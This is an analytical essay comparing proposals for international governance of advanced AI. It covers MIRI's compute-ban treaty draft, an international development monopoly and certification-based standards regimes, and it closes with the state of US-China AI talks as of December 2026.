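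The limits are low by current standards. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Covenant-72B, trained over the internet with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. Each participant in that run would also have had to put its server in a declared facility, because the minimum for taking part was a server with eight B200 chips, which counts as about 18 H100s.

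People could keep using existing models of any size. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights, which no one could recall. The draft therefore sets a separate limit on further training.

The limit on chips is supposed to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are the most that anyone could keep in one place without declaring them. Each performs about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the time they need to reach the banned level is

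10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, at 50% of peak speed.

Few cheats would wait that long, but the limit for further training on an existing model is ten times lower, and the same 16 chips could reach it in six months on the slower assumptions or 73 days on the faster ones. Someone with half a million dollars could therefore download a powerful model and post-train it beyond the legal limit on chips that no inspector was monitoring.

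Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The table gives the draft's estimates of how hard they are to find and the time each would need, under the same two sets of assumptions.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 to 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 to 70 hours |
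| 100,000 | Easy | 3 to 7 hours |

A cluster that inspectors could easily find would finish an illegal training run in hours or days, so inspectors would have to find the chips before training began. Countries would have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Any chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

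Destroying the chips would give far more warning, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But proposals usually have to trade warning time against the useful activity they allow, and Scher and colleagues gave up most of the warning to keep the chips because running existing models is so useful.

### Banning the research too

A fixed compute limit becomes less useful as training gets more efficient, so the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites and on faster or more efficient chips, since a data centre with efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted.

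Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their research ban is the weakest part of the line they draw, because an official would have to judge what a piece of research might lead to. The Transformer began as work on translation, but by one estimate they cite, it cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

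One proposal makes the ban easier to enforce by limiting any training run above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. An unlisted technique in the code would be a violation, whatever the developer wanted it for, so inspectors would not need to establish its purpose. This would keep new methods out of medium-sized lawful runs, but it would not stop someone from inventing them in small experiments, which need no approval, and using them on hidden chips.

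For the rest, the draft relies on officials to interview researchers, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Two governments could plausibly keep track of that many people, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

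The draft is clearer than the 1946 report about who can change the limits. A technical body would propose changes, and either the United States or China could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This is much faster than the 14 months the US government took to rewrite its rules on dangerous virus research, though a dispute between the two countries could undo an urgent change. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold, which would require it to judge what a large model was for.

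One of the draft's assumptions may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could do little to speed up AI research, so letting people run them posed no great danger. They warned that a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if models could substantially automate AI development. METR's finding that AI help accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that models are close to that point. A ban on training would leave those models running, and inspectors would have to tell which were serving customers and which were doing forbidden research. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the same limits.

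### A single international developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, returns to the 1946 idea of a monopoly. It proposes that only one body in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which can match people at every kind of mental work.) Member countries would ban all other development of advanced AI, but not of narrow AI, and would share the benefits. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree.

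In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe four possible ways to govern AI in countries' military sectors: a non-proliferation treaty with rules on use, close supervision of AI development in every country, the dominance of whichever country gets far enough ahead, and an "International Monopoly" drawn directly from proposals of the early nuclear era. They expect the monopoly to need less invasive monitoring, though it may weaken national sovereignty, and conclude that it is too soon to say which system is most feasible.

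A monopoly on large training runs would probably be easier to monitor than supervised national development, because inspectors would only have to look for large runs outside the authority that held it. But inspectors would have the same simple task under a ban, so a monopoly would be no easier to police than MIRI's treaty. It could become harder, because the authority would keep discovering better methods, and each one that leaked would reduce the compute a cheater needed.

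A monopoly would also give its members stronger AI to use. The authority proposed in 1946 would have leased denatured fuel to national reactors. An AI authority would need to offer something similar, or countries would have little reason to give up their own projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a suitable method, though they recommend it for advanced AI in general. The authority would keep the model's weights, and users would send requests to the model and receive answers only through an application programming interface (API).

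An AI authority that never released its weights would have to run one of the world's largest computing services. Suppose a billion people each received 1,000 tokens a day from a model that uses 200 billion weights per token. On the assumptions used earlier for deployment, this would occupy about 46,000 H100s. If a million of those people also each had a copy of the model working around the clock, the authority would need another 200,000. The authority proposed in 1946 would have generated half the world's atomic power itself, but the AI authority would have to run all its models itself.

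An AI authority's customers would also depend on it more than the 1946 authority's customers would have. If the 1946 authority had stopped supplying a country, the fuel already in the country's reactors would have lasted for a while. A country that relied on the AI authority for answers would lose them as soon as the service stopped. Governments would hesitate to run hospitals or tax offices on such a service unless the authority promised never to cut them off, but that promise would take away one of its best punishments for members that cheat.

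A monopoly could also begin with a group of friendly countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States, that would gradually absorb its members' largest training projects. He argues that it would be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than a project run by one company or country. China might disagree that it is less adversarial, because agreements with adversaries come only in the last of its five phases.

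### National development under international rules

The remaining designs reserve no activity for an authority. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforced them. It would certify countries, and national regulators would oversee companies. Similar bodies already set common standards for aviation and shipping.

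Trade restrictions would enforce the standards. Countries would refuse any import made using AI from an uncertified country, wherever the import came from, and could also stop selling AI chips to uncertified countries. A country might have to adopt these rules to be certified itself. A common weakness of sanctions is that governments must act together to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues point out that under this arrangement they would instead have to act together to avoid punishing one.

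The import rule looks harder to apply now than it did in 2023. If an engineer asks a chatbot to improve the design of a pump, nothing in the pump shows that AI was involved. Customs officers would have to trust the maker's paperwork or assume that AI was involved in everything from an uncertified country. Under the second approach, trading partners would have to stop most trade with that country, which they might refuse to do.

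A larger gap is that the organisation would cover only civilian AI, excluding systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues defend this by arguing that private companies do most of the advanced work, that military agreements would take longer, and that civilian rules would be good practice for military ones. But a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry. MIRI's draft covers military data centres, though it would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them.

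Belfield's International AI Agency would be more like the IAEA. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, and promote AI as well as police it. A Secure Chips Agreement would back it up by letting only countries that followed the agency's rules import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. The IAEA now has 178 member countries, but its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

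He answers three objections to copying the IAEA. Critics say that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, and he replies that testing the models will supply the evidence. They say that software cannot be inspected like uranium, and he replies that training a leading model still takes enormous and expensive equipment. That reply works only for the largest models. Critics also call the IAEA a failure, and he replies that most assessments judge it a success. The agency's loss of access in Iran since 2025 has weakened that reply.

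His main incentive may be weakening too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If so, better chips are still a valuable offer, but Chinese leaders seem willing to give up a lot to avoid depending on them.

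Belfield and MIRI also differ on how their thresholds should change over time. Belfield starts at 10^26 FLOP and would raise the threshold so that it continues to cover only a few of the largest systems. MIRI would ban anything above 10^24 FLOP and might lower that limit as training becomes more efficient. Belfield's approach makes sense if the danger lies in models more capable than any before them and society can cope with earlier ones, while MIRI's makes sense if a certain level of ability is dangerous whenever anyone reaches it.

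| Question | MIRI's ban | International monopoly | National development under rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned or reserved? | Training above 10^24 FLOP, large changes to old models, and research towards superintelligence | Developing the most advanced AI | Nothing by type, only work that breaks the standards |
| Who may do it? | Nobody, apart from exceptions | The authority | Companies and governments |
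| What stays free? | Existing models, small training runs and most specialised AI | Narrow AI and use of the authority's models | Nearly everything |
| How would others find cheating? | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence and interviews | A search for large runs outside the authority | National regulators, with international checks |
| Who moves the line? | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Probably the member governments, advised by the authority's researchers | The international body that sets the standards |

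### Who would hold the power?

All these plans give somebody a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tools in their treaty, such as concentrating chips in a few places and tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair defence of a ban, under which nobody would have superintelligence, but a much weaker defence of a monopoly, whose managers would control the strongest AI in the world. Supporters of a monopoly can say that member governments would watch the managers and one another more closely than anyone watches a company today, but outsiders would have no comparable way to check what they were told.

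Smaller countries have a separate complaint about who makes the decisions. Under MIRI's draft, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model for slightly more than a week on 16 H100s would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Other countries might join the governing council later, but the first two members could keep them out. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven wealthy countries belonged to all of the leading AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading AI companies seats on their organisation's board. This would be fairer, but having more members would probably slow changes to the rules.

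### Hosts and outsiders

A monopoly also needs a site for its computers. A neutral country such as Switzerland might struggle to power them, since a data centre the size of the one at New Carlisle would, at full power, use about a sixth as much electricity as all of Switzerland does. Countries with power to spare, such as the United States and China, are the ones their rivals would least trust to host the site.

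The 1946 proposal to guard against seizure by spreading nuclear plants among countries would not work well for AI. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model the same day, and keeping copies in more countries would give more governments the chance to seize one.

MIRI's draft suggests a partial remedy that was not available in 1946, which is to build chips with a switch that lets the governing council turn them off remotely. If the switch worked, a government that seized the site could not use the chips there, though it might still copy the weights and run them on its own chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they note, gathering chips in known places at least makes them easier for other countries to disable by force.

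Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a member of the NPT either, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Countries that refused to join could undermine any of these plans. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members of their proposed agreement would therefore sell no AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and, as a last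 resort, attack the facilities it was using. Trager and colleagues would begin with a small group of countries and use access to its markets to attract the rest. This is a more peaceful way to gain members, but it would do little about a government that valued advanced AI more than trade.

A member might also decide to withdraw. MIRI would require a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year, the other members could make sure that the country did not leave with the means to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to build it might not cooperate, so the withdrawal clause depends on the same threat of force.

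### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that the IAEA mostly inspects regional powers, and that AI may be harder to inspect than past weapons were. Inspectors can count shells without making them less effective, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows about it.

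Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, share data from missile tests and admit inspectors. For 13 years, an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors at the gates of former missile factories weigh and sometimes X-ray the trucks that came out.

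These cases show that great powers will accept intrusive inspection when they get the same access in return. They do not quite answer the argument by Emery-Xu and colleagues, because the countries involved were limiting weapons they already had and kept plenty of others. The ban on laser weapons designed to blind people is a closer precedent, because governments agreed to it before the weapons were widely used, but armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. A halt to AI training might be easier to accept than giving up AI altogether, because every country would keep its existing models.

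### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly proposed any of these designs, and the United States and China are discussing much smaller steps. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year the two countries' presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

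Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they added a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), and the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

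The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

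The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told reporters afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation began. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. An officer who approved a list of a thousand targets in one minute would be involved in some sense, and the other country could not know how carefully the officer had read it.

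Plans for the alert channel are also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

None of this limits training, chips or research. Shared testing methods could eventually become the kind of common standard Trager and Belfield have in mind. MIRI also expects countries to start with small steps, and its suggested route to a treaty includes direct channels between officials. Under that plan, both countries would also track their own chips, tell each other about large training runs and test ways of verifying limits, but neither government has publicly agreed to do any of these.

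The UN is no closer to separating dangerous from safe AI activities. General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, and the United States objected even to November's draft on discussing non-military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
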